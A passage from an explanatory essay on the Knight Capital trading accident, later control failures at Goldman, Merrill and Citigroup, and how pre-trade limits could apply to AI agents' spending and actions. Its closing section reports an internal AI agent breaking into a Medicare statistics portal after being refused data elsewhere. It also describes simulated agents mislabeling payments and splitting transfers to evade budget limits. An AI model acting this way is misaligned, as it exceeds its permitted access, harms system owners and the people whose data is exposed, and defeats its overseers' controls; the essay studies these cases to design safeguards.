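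Finally, Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident. Its technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so the flagged orders activated it there too, which made the problem worse. The SEC did not say when this happened, so it is unclear whether it explains the peak at 9:58.

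Other traders could not understand why Knight had not switched the system off. A high-speed trading specialist told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that every firm where he had worked had an automatic kill switch. Knight gave no public explanation at the time, and the SEC's order says only that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, a technician would have had to decide on the spot whether to cut off a router that handled at least 1 percent of all US share trading.

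### How much would a working limit have saved?

A rough calculation gives a sense of how much the missing connection to the $2 million limit mattered. Knight's unwanted positions came to $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion, and 45 minutes is 2,700 seconds:

- $6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second
- $2 million ÷ $2.5 million per second ≈ 0.8 seconds

If the limit had blocked further orders, Knight would have reached it in under a second. This is an illustration, not a reconstruction, and it rests on several assumptions:

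- Knight built up its positions at a steady pace.
- The account started the day empty.
- The final positions are a fair measure of what the limit would have counted as trading went on.
- The system would have counted each order before sending it and blocked the next one immediately.

The first assumption is certainly wrong, since trading started slowly and peaked at 9:58, but this hardly affects the conclusion. If Knight's positions had at first grown at only a hundredth of the average pace, the account would have taken about 80 seconds to reach its $2 million limit and would still have stopped there.

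The last assumption is more of a problem because the 33 Account received positions only after the trades had happened and Knight's systems had failed to match them. A block tied to the account would have come late, and at the average pace every ten seconds of delay would have added about $25 million to the positions. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so a block based on it alone might have had to halt the whole firm. Halting 10 percent of US share trading over a $2 million discrepancy would be a costly false alarm. A limit on SMARS's own orders would have avoided both problems.

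The rule also required a threshold for the whole firm, which would have had to be far larger than $2 million. At the end of 2011, Knight's ordinary stock positions were about $1.42 billion long and $1.37 billion short, or $2.8 billion in total. The table compares the account limit with a hypothetical firm-wide threshold of $4 billion. It assumes the same steady pace and a loss of about 7 cents on every dollar of unwanted positions, which was Knight's actual loss rate.

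| Limit that blocks orders | Time to reach it | Unwanted positions | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | Never | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| $4 billion for the whole firm | 8 minutes | $1.2 billion | $84 million |
| $2 million for the account | Under 1 second | $2 million | $140,000 |

The losses in the last two rows are probably too high, because smaller positions would have moved prices less. Knight could probably have survived an $84 million loss without a rescue. Still, the firm-wide threshold lets through about 600 times as much as the account limit, because it has to leave room for everything else the firm does. A firm that wants to catch a fault like this quickly needs small limits on individual systems as well as a large one on the total.

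Comparing SMARS's output with its input would have worked even better, because it would have stopped each order at the number of shares the customer wanted. Unlike the dollar limits, though, it would not have caught a fault that produced bad parent orders.

### Reviews that missed the router

The SEC (2013) brought its first enforcement action under the market access rule against Knight. It found that Knight had broken the rule because it lacked adequate checks immediately before orders reached the market and had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block them. Knight's procedures for installing code and responding to incidents were also inadequate under the rule, as were its reviews and its written description of its controls. Knight broke separate rules by mislabeling short sales and failing to arrange to borrow the shares it was selling.

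Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of its loss from the accident. The SEC also censured the firm and required it to hire an independent consultant.

Before the rule took effect in July 2011, Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. The review mostly consisted of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended, which they did. Nobody asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or noticed that PMON could not block an order. Later reviews had the same gap, and staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

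Knight also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

Part of the explanation may be that people in the industry thought of the rule as protection against customers. Flanagan (2012) wrote in *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight* that the accident undermined the idea that pre-trade rules were aimed mainly at hedge funds and other investors. In his testimony, Joyce had praised the SEC's "sponsored access rules", a name that leaves out brokers' own trading. A firm that was thinking of customers could easily have put its checks where customers' orders came in, as Knight did.

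The chief executive's annual certification was defective too. In March 2012 he signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, advised other brokers to check their own certifications. Better wording would not have protected Knight, because the chief executive would then have certified in good faith that its controls complied when they did not.

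### Is this only hindsight?

In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the engineer John Allspaw argued that the SEC's order cannot explain the accident and that nobody should use it to prevent another one. The SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with the rule, and it did not explore why the decisions of Knight's staff made sense to them at the time. Share trading also has no independent accident investigator like the one for US aviation. Allspaw objected to the phrase "reasonably designed" as well, because people tend to judge a design by its outcome. Nobody called Knight's controls unreasonable on July 31, the day before the accident, although they were the same.

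The SEC wrote that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the accident. That is true, but many other measures Knight could have taken might have averted it too. Removing newly installed code is a natural response when trouble starts just after an installation. It is hard to tell from the SEC's order alone whether Knight's engineers were unusually careless.

The argument is much weaker for the capital threshold. The rule had required an automatic block since 2011, and even without an accident, anyone who looked at PMON could have seen that it didn't provide one. Allspaw skipped the SEC's findings on capital thresholds, commenting that they had little value for explanation or prevention. They do little to explain why Power Peg ran, but a threshold limits the damage from a fault that nobody has predicted or understood. One reader replied that a firm also needs independent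 checks that can limit the damage, however good its software practices are.

### What the SEC told Knight to fix

The consultant had to review four areas in particular: how Knight installed new code, its order routers, its firm-wide thresholds and how they automatically blocked orders before trading, and its plans for responding to incidents. The last three suggest how to build checks that still work when other software fails.

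The final check should come after all the software that can create or change an order. Knight's early checks helped catch customers' mistakes, but errors introduced after them went straight to the market. The final check should probably also be simple and share as little code as possible with the system it protects. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, discuss the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that safety features can themselves cause accidents by making a system more complicated. Power Peg's counter is a modest example of a safeguard inside a complex program failing without anyone noticing.

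The check also has to block orders by itself. Knight had a limit, a monitoring screen and 97 emails, but each depended on staff to notice and act, and 45 minutes was not enough time for them to do so.

A firm should decide in advance who can shut a system down and under what conditions. A written procedure can cover this because disconnecting a router does not require a diagnosis. Kitchen Soap questions written procedures here because diagnosing a fault takes experience and improvisation. Knight's team tried to understand the problem first, and each minute spent on this cost the firm about $10 million on average.

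*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws a different lesson from the case and recommends automated rollback, which returns software to its previous version when something goes wrong. Knight's team rolled back by hand, which spread the fault from one server to the other seven. Automated rollback would have spread it faster. Rollback is safe only if the old software can handle the inputs it receives, and on August 1 customers were still sending orders with a flag that the old software misread. Stopping the orders first would have been safe with either version.

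## What has the rule achieved, and where have checks still failed?

The market access rule seems to have made share trading slightly cheaper, which was not its main purpose. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure. Brokers with checks in place have still sent badly mistaken orders to exchanges, sometimes because an employee switched off a check or clicked through a warning, and sometimes because the limit was far too high to stop the order.

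### The effect on trading costs

The rule took effect in two steps. Checks on individual orders became compulsory on July 14, 2011, but brokers had until November to comply with the requirements on total risk, as A-Team Insight's *Not Much Ado About …* reported that day. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, used the second step as a natural experiment, comparing trading in US stocks before and after November 30, 2011, when brokers first had to check orders against total credit and capital thresholds.

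Any delay likely hurt traders who profit from being faster than market makers. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at $20.01 when news raises their value to $20.05. If a fast trader buys before the market maker can withdraw the offer, the market maker loses 4 cents a share. Economists call this adverse selection, and market makers cover the cost by charging everyone a little more.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the new checks slowed orders down and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market. Market makers then had a better chance to correct their prices in time. (A check on exposure has no reason to delay a cancellation, which may be why the rule slowed market makers less than the traders who were picking them off.)

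The *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"* gives detailed results for 120 stocks, split equally into large, medium and small, from October 2011 to January 2012. After November 30, the number of quotes fell by about 24 percent and trades by about 15 percent. The share of trades that hit a new price roughly 200 microseconds after it appeared fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that took more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points.

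To measure trading costs, the study splits what a trader pays into two parts:

effective spread = price impact + realized spread

The effective spread is the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices at that moment. Price impact, a measure of adverse selection, is how far the midpoint then moves against the market maker. The realized spread is what the market maker keeps after price impact. The table converts the study's percentages into dollars for a $10,000 trade, with price impact measured after five seconds.

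| | Average | Change after November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Price impact | $3.65 | Down about 50 cents |
| Realized spread | $3.06 | No significant change |
| Effective spread | $6.71 | Down about 40 cents |

Adverse selection fell by about 14 percent and the cost of trading by about 6 percent. Market makers' earnings hardly changed, so competition seems to have made them pass the whole benefit on to the people they traded with. The saving is modest, and smaller than the 9.6 percent fall in effective spreads reported in an earlier version of the research, which Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013) quotes.

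The threshold became compulsory for every broker on the same day, so other market changes around that time could explain the result. Chakrabarty and colleagues adjusted for each stock's price, volatility and trading volume, and for a general trend over time. They also ran the same test on November 30, 2012, when no new rule took effect, and found no significant change in price impact.

They then compared the 80 medium and small stocks with 80 Canadian stocks of similar size that did not trade in the United States. Quoting fell sharply in the US stocks and rose in the Canadian ones. The estimated spread fell in both countries, but nearly three times as much in the United States. The rule therefore probably did not cause all of the improvement, but it may well have caused most of it.

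The July deadline, when checks on individual orders became compulsory, brought no such improvement. Those checks may have been too quick to matter, or most brokers may have installed them early. A-Team Insight inferred from the lack of fuss on the day that most firms had already found a way to comply.

The study doesn't show whether the checks prevented accidents, because it measures trading costs, not mistaken orders blocked or losses avoided. If costs fell because of the delay, a check that added the same delay but never caught an error would have lowered them just as much.

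### A block that an employee lifted

On August 20, 2013, a year after Knight's accident, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour. The firm had introduced software to match its own options orders with those of customers. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, these orders should have stayed inside the matching system until a suitable customer order arrived. A configuration error turned them into live orders and priced each at $1, whatever the option was worth.

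The orders went out before regular trading began. About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, then traded within minutes of the opening.

Goldman's automatic check shut off outgoing options messages when their rate passed a certain level, but an employee lifted the blocks, the SEC (2015) found. He did so repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterward, according to SEC Actions. The employee worked in a unit called Mission Control that monitored the bank's trading systems. He believed he had the authority to lift the blocks, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

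Goldman had a policy on lifting these blocks but had not distributed it properly, and the staff responsible did not fully understand it. A hard block that one person can lift without asking anyone is not much better than a soft alert. It is reasonable to let someone override a rate limit, since a busy morning can trigger it when nothing is wrong, but that person should at least have to find out why it triggered.

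Goldman's price check was also too loose, because it allowed a much wider range of prices before the market opened than during regular hours. The SEC found that limits like those for regular hours would have stopped thousands of the $1 orders.

Goldman faced a potential loss of $500 million but lost about $38 million, because exchanges later canceled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. Knight got very little relief of this kind.

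The investigation also found a fault that played no part in the accident. Goldman calculated its capital usage only once every 30 minutes, and nothing would have stopped orders automatically if the firm had exceeded its capital threshold. For several months, the calculation also left out some business units. At Knight's average pace, a firm could build up more than $4 billion of unwanted positions between calculations. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

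### Limits that almost nothing could reach

Merrill Lynch had hard blocks on the size, value and price of each order, and a check for duplicates. These checks stayed on but failed because the limits were so high that very damaging orders stayed below them.

For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill Lynch would accept a single order for 5 million shares, or about 63 days' worth of trading. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the firm caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. In two of them, a company's share price fell by 99 percent and recovered within seconds.

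SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* describes two of the orders. In September 2012, a customer wanted to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over a day, but a Merrill trader accidentally sent the whole order for immediate execution. The price rose 4 percent in under two seconds. In April 2013, the firm used the wrong algorithm for an order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell more than 99 percent, also in under two seconds.

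Both customers did want to trade that many shares, but the timing was wrong. A size check can catch that mistake only if its limit reflects how much the market can absorb at once. Merrill's limits for most institutional orders ranged from 5 million to 25 million shares, and even the Qualys order was less than a tenth of the lowest limit. After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut some of its 25-million-share limits to 50,000 shares, which would have been low enough to block both orders.

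Senior managers of the business units had chosen many of the thresholds. A manager whose customers complain about rejected orders has a reason to set limits high, and the harm from a sudden price crash falls largely on others in the market. The rule bars customers from controlling the checks because of this kind of conflict of interest, but a broker's own trading managers can have a similar one.

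Merrill reviewed its controls periodically and concluded that they were working as expected. As at Knight, the reviewers confirmed that the checks existed and functioned, but never asked whether the limits were low enough to stop harmful orders. A simple test would have been to check whether the current limits would stop a few orders that had already caused trouble.

The SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million, its highest penalty under the rule at the time. Exchanges fined the firm another $3 million, according to *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*.

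### 711 warnings at once

In the third case, hard blocks and soft alerts acted on the same order, with very different results. It happened in London, where the US rule does not apply but UK regulators require similar controls. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million typed that value into the field for the number of units, creating a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

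Two UK regulators later fined the bank. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises firms' conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises their financial soundness. The amounts below come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

| Stage | Stopped | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
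| Soft alerts and a final confirmation, which the trader accepts | Nothing | $196 billion |
| Blocks on entry to the trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions while the orders are trading | $163 billion | About $26 billion |

The trader noticed the mistake and canceled the rest of the order 14 minutes after placing it, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

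The order-entry system had shown the trader 711 warnings in a single pop-up window. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings, all of which the trader could override without reading. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. A final window then showed the total value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The system's design contributed to the trader's error. It mixed messages that required a decision with messages that did not, and let the trader dismiss hundreds of them with one click. The number of warnings should have been a sign that something was badly wrong. A system could easily impose a hard block on any order that triggers more than a handful of soft alerts.

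Citigroup's hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each stock separately. The limit was $2 billion per stock, and the average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion. The bank later reduced the limit to $250 million, but 349 orders just below that level could still add up to $87 billion. The London desk had no hard block on the value of the whole basket, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013.

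When markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, Citigroup loosened another important control, which suspends live orders. Two years later, nobody had checked whether the new level was still suitable.

Human monitoring also failed, as the pop-up had. Eight minutes before the order, the team that normally monitored such trades handed the job to another desk because of staff leave. That desk received 284 alerts about the basket and escalated none of them. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts it should have shown. That team emailed a colleague 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order, and followed up four hours later.

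Apart from the automatic blocks, the trading algorithm's design probably helped most, because it spread the orders over the rest of the day. In the earlier formula, *r* × *v* × *T*, the value of each order was enormous, but the slow trading rate gave the trader time to notice. If the algorithm had tried to sell everything immediately, canceling after 14 minutes would have helped far less.

The PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls in the four years before the accident. It also criticized the firm for testing each system separately and never testing how an order passed between them. The two fines came to £61.6 million after a 30 percent discount for settling, according to the Bank of England, and exceeded Citigroup's losses on the trades.

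### What examiners still find

Brokers still make many of the same mistakes. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, found in its 2026 oversight report that some firms set market access limits that were unreasonable for their business or kept no record of why they chose them. It also found poor procedures for changing limits during the day, including for making sure that temporary increases expire. Citigroup's pandemic setting shows the danger of leaving a temporary increase in place for years.

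Some firms exempt certain order types from their price checks, as Knight did with orders for the opening auction. Others rely on several separate systems without adding up a customer's activity across them, or let an exchange choose their limits.

FINRA does not say how many firms had each fault, so its list cannot show whether compliance is improving. The list also makes the industry look worse than it is, because examiners look for problems. Even so, they are still finding basic faults 15 years after the rule took effect.

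The good practices FINRA describes would have helped in all three cases above. FINRA suggests that firms compare an order's size with the stock's average daily trading volume, which would have caught Merrill's worst orders. For soft alerts, it recommends written steps for deciding whether to release an order, a recorded reason for each release, and a separate review by a supervisor. It also wants firms to test whether their hard blocks trigger, for example with a large order in a stock that rarely trades.

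### Is the rule too vague?

The SEC's 2016 announcement lists penalties against Merrill and five other firms (Knight, Goldman, Latour Trading, Morgan Stanley and Wedbush) that total $42.94 million. *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* (Bashur and Eckert, 2021) puts all fines under the rule in its first decade at about $80 million. That averages less than $6,000 a year for each of the roughly 1,375 brokers the SEC expected would have to comply. For most firms, the fear of a loss like Knight's is probably a stronger reason to have good checks than the fear of a fine.

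Bashur and Eckert complain that the rule has been a textbook case of "regulation by enforcement". They say the SEC gave too little formal guidance, so brokers had to work out what the rule required from scattered informal advice and cases against other firms. The summary of their article, JD Supra's *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule* (2021), describes the result as unclear standards and moving targets. The timing gives their complaint some support, since SEC staff didn't publish their main set of answers about the rule until April 2014, almost three years after the first compliance date and after the accidents at Knight and Goldman.

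Merrill's numbers illustrate why the SEC did not write fixed limits into the rule. A cap of 50,000 shares per order would be a nuisance in a stock that trades tens of millions of shares a day, but in the stock that traded 79,000 a day, it would allow one order to make up more than 60 percent of a normal day's trading.

The complaint is weak in the worst cases. The rule plainly requires an automatic block at the capital threshold, and neither Knight nor Goldman had one. Merrill didn't need guidance to see that an order for 63 days' worth of trading was too large. The complaint is stronger for a careful broker choosing between limits of, say, 5 percent and 20 percent of a day's trading.

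A rule could avoid much of this uncertainty without fixing a number of shares. For example, it could require a limit set as a percentage of average daily trading, and let brokers depart from a standard figure if they recorded why. But a more detailed rule would not necessarily be better. The UK kept the EU's longer list of compulsory checks, yet Citigroup's limit on the value of each order was $2 billion.

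### Counting accidents that did not happen

The cases in this section cannot show how often checks fail, because successful checks leave little public evidence. When a broker's system rejects an order and someone corrects it, the only record is a line in a private log. A failed check can lead to a market crash, an investigation and a detailed official account.

Even a complete count of rejected orders would not reveal the losses prevented. Many rejected orders would have been harmless, and others would have run into a later check. The Citigroup case is unusual because the regulators published the value of the orders that each stage stopped, so it allows a rough estimate:

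- Of the $189 billion that reached the trading algorithm, $1.4 billion traded before the trader canceled, or about 0.7 percent.
- If the $248 billion that the first hard blocks stopped had traded at the same rate, Citigroup would have sold another $1.8 billion of shares.
- Citigroup lost about 3.4 percent of the value of what it sold. At that rate, the extra loss would have been about $63 million.

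On this estimate, blocking $248 billion of orders saved the bank $63 million. The true figure could be higher, because heavier selling would have pushed prices down further, or lower, because other controls might have suspended more of the orders. Either way, the benefit was far smaller than the value of the blocked orders.

Comparing the number of disasters before and after the rule does not help much either, because they are so rare. Suppose that without the rule, accidents as large as Knight's would happen at random, once every ten years on average. The chance of a decade without one would be *e*⁻¹, or about 37 percent, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that the rule works. Other things also changed over the same period. Exchanges introduced new limits on sudden price movements, and Knight's near-collapse gave every trading firm a reason to look at its own systems.

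Better evidence would have to come from brokers' records. A regulator could collect a sample of blocked orders, identify which were mistakes, and simulate what each would have done to prices and the broker's finances. It would also need to count the legitimate orders that the same limits rejected, since a broker could prevent every accident by blocking every order.

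## What would the same limits look like for an AI agent's actions?

Nearly every check in the market access rule has a close equivalent for an agent that spends money. A purchase has a price, just as an order does, so a gateway can limit the size of each purchase, block repeats and cap total spending. The checks don't carry over to actions without a price, such as deleting a database, revealing a password or entering someone else's computer system. Those actions may also be impossible to undo, and a single small one can cause all the damage.

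### Translating the checks

Suppose a small company gives an agent a payment card, an email account and access to its computers. The table shows how each of the rule's checks might apply. The numbers are invented, and the company would have to choose its own, as a broker does.

| Check on orders | Purchases and bookings | Emails | Code and paid online services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted customers and securities | Approved sellers and types of goods | Approved recipients | Approved programs, folders and services |
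| Maximum size of an order | $500 per purchase | 20 recipients per email | 100 files changed per command |
| Limit over a short period | 10 purchases an hour | 30 emails an hour | $20 of charges an hour |
| Duplicate test | Same item from the same seller | Same text to the same person | Same job on the same data |
| Threshold on total exposure | $5,000 a month, including unpaid bookings | 500 recipients a month | $1,000 a month |

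These limits are easiest to apply to agents that trade. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists limits on order value, position size, total exposure, daily loss and the number of orders per period. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Several contracts can depend on the same event, so the agent's designers also cap its total stake on each event. A purchasing agent could have a similar cap for each supplier.

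The prediction-market agent also stops opening new positions when its portfolio has fallen too far from its peak value. If the peak was $10,000 and the halt is set at 20 percent, new positions stop at $8,000. The halt is a useful backstop, but it takes effect only after the agent has lost money.

For paid online services, the company may want to limit more than spending. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes budgets for money, time, energy and tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies usually charge.

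None of these limits should depend on the agent's cooperation. *Beyond Forecasting* keeps its checks out of the agent's written instructions because earlier research found that language models follow such guidance unreliably. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* recommends putting position sizes and loss limits in ordinary code that the model cannot rewrite. Like a broker's customer, the agent should have no way to raise its own limit.

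*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that a confidence score cannot replace a ceiling on an agent's action. The score only estimates how likely the agent is to be wrong, so a company that lets an agent act alone when the model is confident still needs a ceiling to limit the damage from a mistake.

Agents that run code pose an extra problem because one tool call can start a program that takes thousands of actions. A gateway that approves the program but doesn't check those actions leaves the same gap as Knight's early checks, which didn't cover the orders its router created. The limit of 100 changed files would have to be enforced where the files are stored, since the gateway may be unable to determine from the program how many it will change.

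### Limiting what the agent may touch

In trading, a list of permitted securities is a fairly minor check. A similar list of permitted actions matters much more for an agent with a web browser and a company's passwords, because the agent can do far more than place orders.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that may trade shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple but may not trade options or futures. The gateway must refuse anything else, even if the broker and the account would allow it. The company in the example could list approved airlines and hotels in the same way.

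The list has to specify actions as well as tools, since the same database tool may be able to both read and delete records. That distinction can be hard to enforce. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that a database command beginning with SELECT, the usual word for requesting data, may still change data. It is safer to permit only a few exact forms of command than to search each command for dangerous words.

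### Comparing actions with the task

Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A gateway can make a similar comparison for an AI agent by treating the agent's task as the incoming order and its actions as the outgoing ones. If an employee asks the agent to book a hotel in Lyon for three nights for at most $600, the gateway could create a temporary permission for one booking that meets those terms. It would then reject a second booking even if the company had thousands of dollars left in its monthly budget.

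This works well for narrow tasks. But if the employee writes "sort out the Lyon trip", the agent might reasonably book trains, restaurants and a meeting room, and the request sets no limit on the number of bookings or their cost. Somebody has to turn the request into limits. If another language model does this, it may misread the request, so the check would be less dependable than subtracting one number of shares from another. The company could reduce this risk by keeping its fixed limits in place and using the task only to narrow them.

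The comparison also cannot catch a mistake in the task itself. If the employee types Lyon but means London, the gateway will let the agent book Lyon because the booking matches the request.

### Counting money the agent has promised to spend

An agent can commit a company to spending money long before any money leaves its account, for instance by reserving hotel rooms. Brokers have the same problem with open orders, and a similar formula can deal with it. The gateway accepts a request only if

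*S* + Σ *wᵢvᵢ* + *v* ≤ *L*

where *S* is the money already spent, *v* is the value of the new request and *L* is the limit. Each open commitment has a value *vᵢ* and a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1, which reflects how likely the company is to end up paying. The symbol Σ means that the gateway adds up these weighted values. The formula resembles the earlier one for a broker's customer, except that each commitment can have its own weight and the new request always counts in full.

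Suppose the limit is $5,000, the agent has spent $3,800, and it has $900 of open bookings. It now asks to spend another $400.

- With the open bookings at full weight, the total is $3,800 + $900 + $400 = $5,100, so the gateway rejects the request.
- With the open bookings at half weight, the total is $3,800 + $450 + $400 = $4,650, so the gateway accepts it.

In the second case, the company could end up paying for everything, which would cost $5,100 and exceed the limit by $100.

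Further requests can make the overshoot much larger. If the $400 request is itself a booking, it becomes an open commitment and then counts as only $200. The total falls to $4,450, leaving room for another $550. If the agent keeps making small bookings, its open commitments can approach $2,400, because half of that plus the $3,800 already spent equals the $5,000 limit. The final bill could then approach $6,200.

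A half weight is reasonable if the company usually cancels about half its bookings. Like a broker's discount, though, it can fail in a malfunction, because an agent stuck in a loop may cancel none. A second limit of perhaps $5,500, with everything counted at full weight, would keep the flexibility and cap the overshoot.

Weights also need to change over time. A hotel room might have a low weight while cancellation is free, but its weight should rise to 1 when the cancellation deadline passes. A nonrefundable ticket should have a weight of 1 from the start.

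### Setting and protecting the values

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, proposes a similar rule that limits expected losses instead of spending. In a simulation of purchasing agents, an attempt to reverse a purchase recovers 75 percent of its value on average. The system counts 52 percent of each purchase's value against the budget, a loss that only one purchase in 20 would exceed. A $400 purchase would therefore use $208 of the budget, about twice the average loss.

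Mohammadi then tested what happens when the charges are wrong. When they were half the correct amount, actual losses exceeded the limit in 32 percent of runs, and nothing in the accounts revealed the problem. When they were four times too high, the agents could complete only 5 percent of the business they proposed. It makes sense to err on the high side, because staff would quickly notice that error.

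The gateway must also determine the values itself. In another version of the simulation, dishonest agents labeled final payments as refundable to get a lower charge, and losses exceeded the limit in 77 percent of runs. Mohammadi's system therefore identifies each type of action from the tool and service involved. When it cannot identify an action, it applies the highest charge that might apply.

Splitting a payment is another way around a limit on each action. In the simulation, an attacker got a $1.5 million transfer past the individual limits by splitting it into small pieces. A limit on the total let through $459,000, no matter how small the pieces were.

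An agent could also overspend by sending several requests at once. Suppose $600 of the budget remains and two $400 requests arrive together. If the gateway checks both before recording either, both will pass. Mohammadi's system sets the money aside in the same step as the check, then confirms the charge if the purchase goes through or releases the money if it fails. This took 2.6 millionths of a second in a test on one computer, but the test didn't keep the permanent records a real system would need. Delays that worried high-frequency traders would make little difference to an agent that takes seconds to choose its next action.

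### A purchase that repeats

Suppose the agent orders a $40 item, but the seller's website is slow and no confirmation arrives. The agent assumes the order failed and keeps reordering, although each order succeeds.

Each $40 purchase passes the $500 size check. A duplicate check for the same item from the same seller stops the second purchase. The $5,000 cap alone would allow 125 purchases if the agent had spent nothing (125 × $40 = $5,000), or seven if the company had already used $4,700.

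A limit of ten purchases an hour would not stop the loop, but the agent would need about 12 hours to make 125 purchases. That gives someone time to notice, unless the loop runs when nobody is working, such as over a weekend.

The duplicate test is the best defense here, but it is also the least reliable at separating faults from legitimate requests. Two employees may each need the same $40 train ticket on the same morning. Many payment services let the buyer attach a unique reference to a purchase and ignore a second request with the same reference. This stops a simple retry from causing a second purchase, but an agent that restarts the purchase from the beginning may create a new reference each time.

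Language models also make duplicates harder to recognize. A faulty trading algorithm often repeats itself exactly, but an agent may try a different seller, choose a similar product or reword an email. The gateway can compare each purchase's purpose with the assigned task, but that again requires interpreting language. The cap matters because it works even when the gateway misses a duplicate.

### Why most actions have no quoted price

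A broker can reject an obvious mistake by comparing an order with the quoted price, without knowing anything about the customer's plans. The quoted price is a convenient reference because it is public and moves with the market. The traders who set it lose money when they get it wrong, so a customer's faulty program usually has little influence over it.

Even in financial markets, this reference can be poor, because some options trade so rarely that the best buying and selling prices are far apart. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* recommends that brokers reject agents' market orders in such options, since a market order accepts whatever price is available.

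Some other agent actions have a reasonable reference value to check against. A refund should not exceed what the customer paid, and an invoice should match the order for the goods. For a standard product, the gateway could look up the price at other shops and reject an offer far above it.

For most agent actions, no public source gives a correct value, such as the right number of emails to send or files to delete. Deleting 10,000 files could be a routine clean-up of temporary copies or the loss of a year's work, and the two commands might look almost the same. The gateway could compare the number with what the agent normally deletes, but that check would flag a harmless annual clean-up and miss the deletion of one vital file.

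A price also gives different actions a common unit. An order for $6,000 of one share uses as much of a trading limit as an order for $6,000 of another. But no agreed number of deleted files equals one leaked password, so there is no value to use for *v* in the admission formula for these actions.

Rate limits and fast shutdowns also help less. If a single action reveals a company's customer list, limiting the agent to one action an hour does not prevent the leak, and shutting the agent down within a second does not undo it, because the recipient already has the list.

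### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent took this kind of action when it broke into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says that the unauthorized access happened during training and evaluation, and apologizes for it.

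The direct harm seems to have been limited. In an email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI said the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. An agent with the same access to a more sensitive system could have done far more damage.

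Most of the limits in the first table would not have stopped this. The agent did not need to buy anything, so a spending cap would have had no effect. It needed only one successful entry, so limits on speed and repetition would probably have made no difference.

A list of approved websites for research on Australian medical spending would probably have included the Medicare statistics site, so it wouldn't have stopped the agent. Comparing the agent's actions with its task might also have failed, because the agent was looking for relevant information in a relevant place. The problem was how it got the information. To catch that, the gateway would have had to distinguish ordinary use of a public site from an intrusion.

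The acceptable number of intrusions is zero, so nobody needs to put a price on one to set a limit, but intrusions are hard to recognize. The agent's earlier failure suggests a simple rule of stopping an agent and alerting a person when it keeps trying to get data that a service has refused to give it. This might have stopped the agent before it reached the Medicare portal. It would also interrupt many harmless agents that run into a login page, so the company would have to decide how many refusals to allow.

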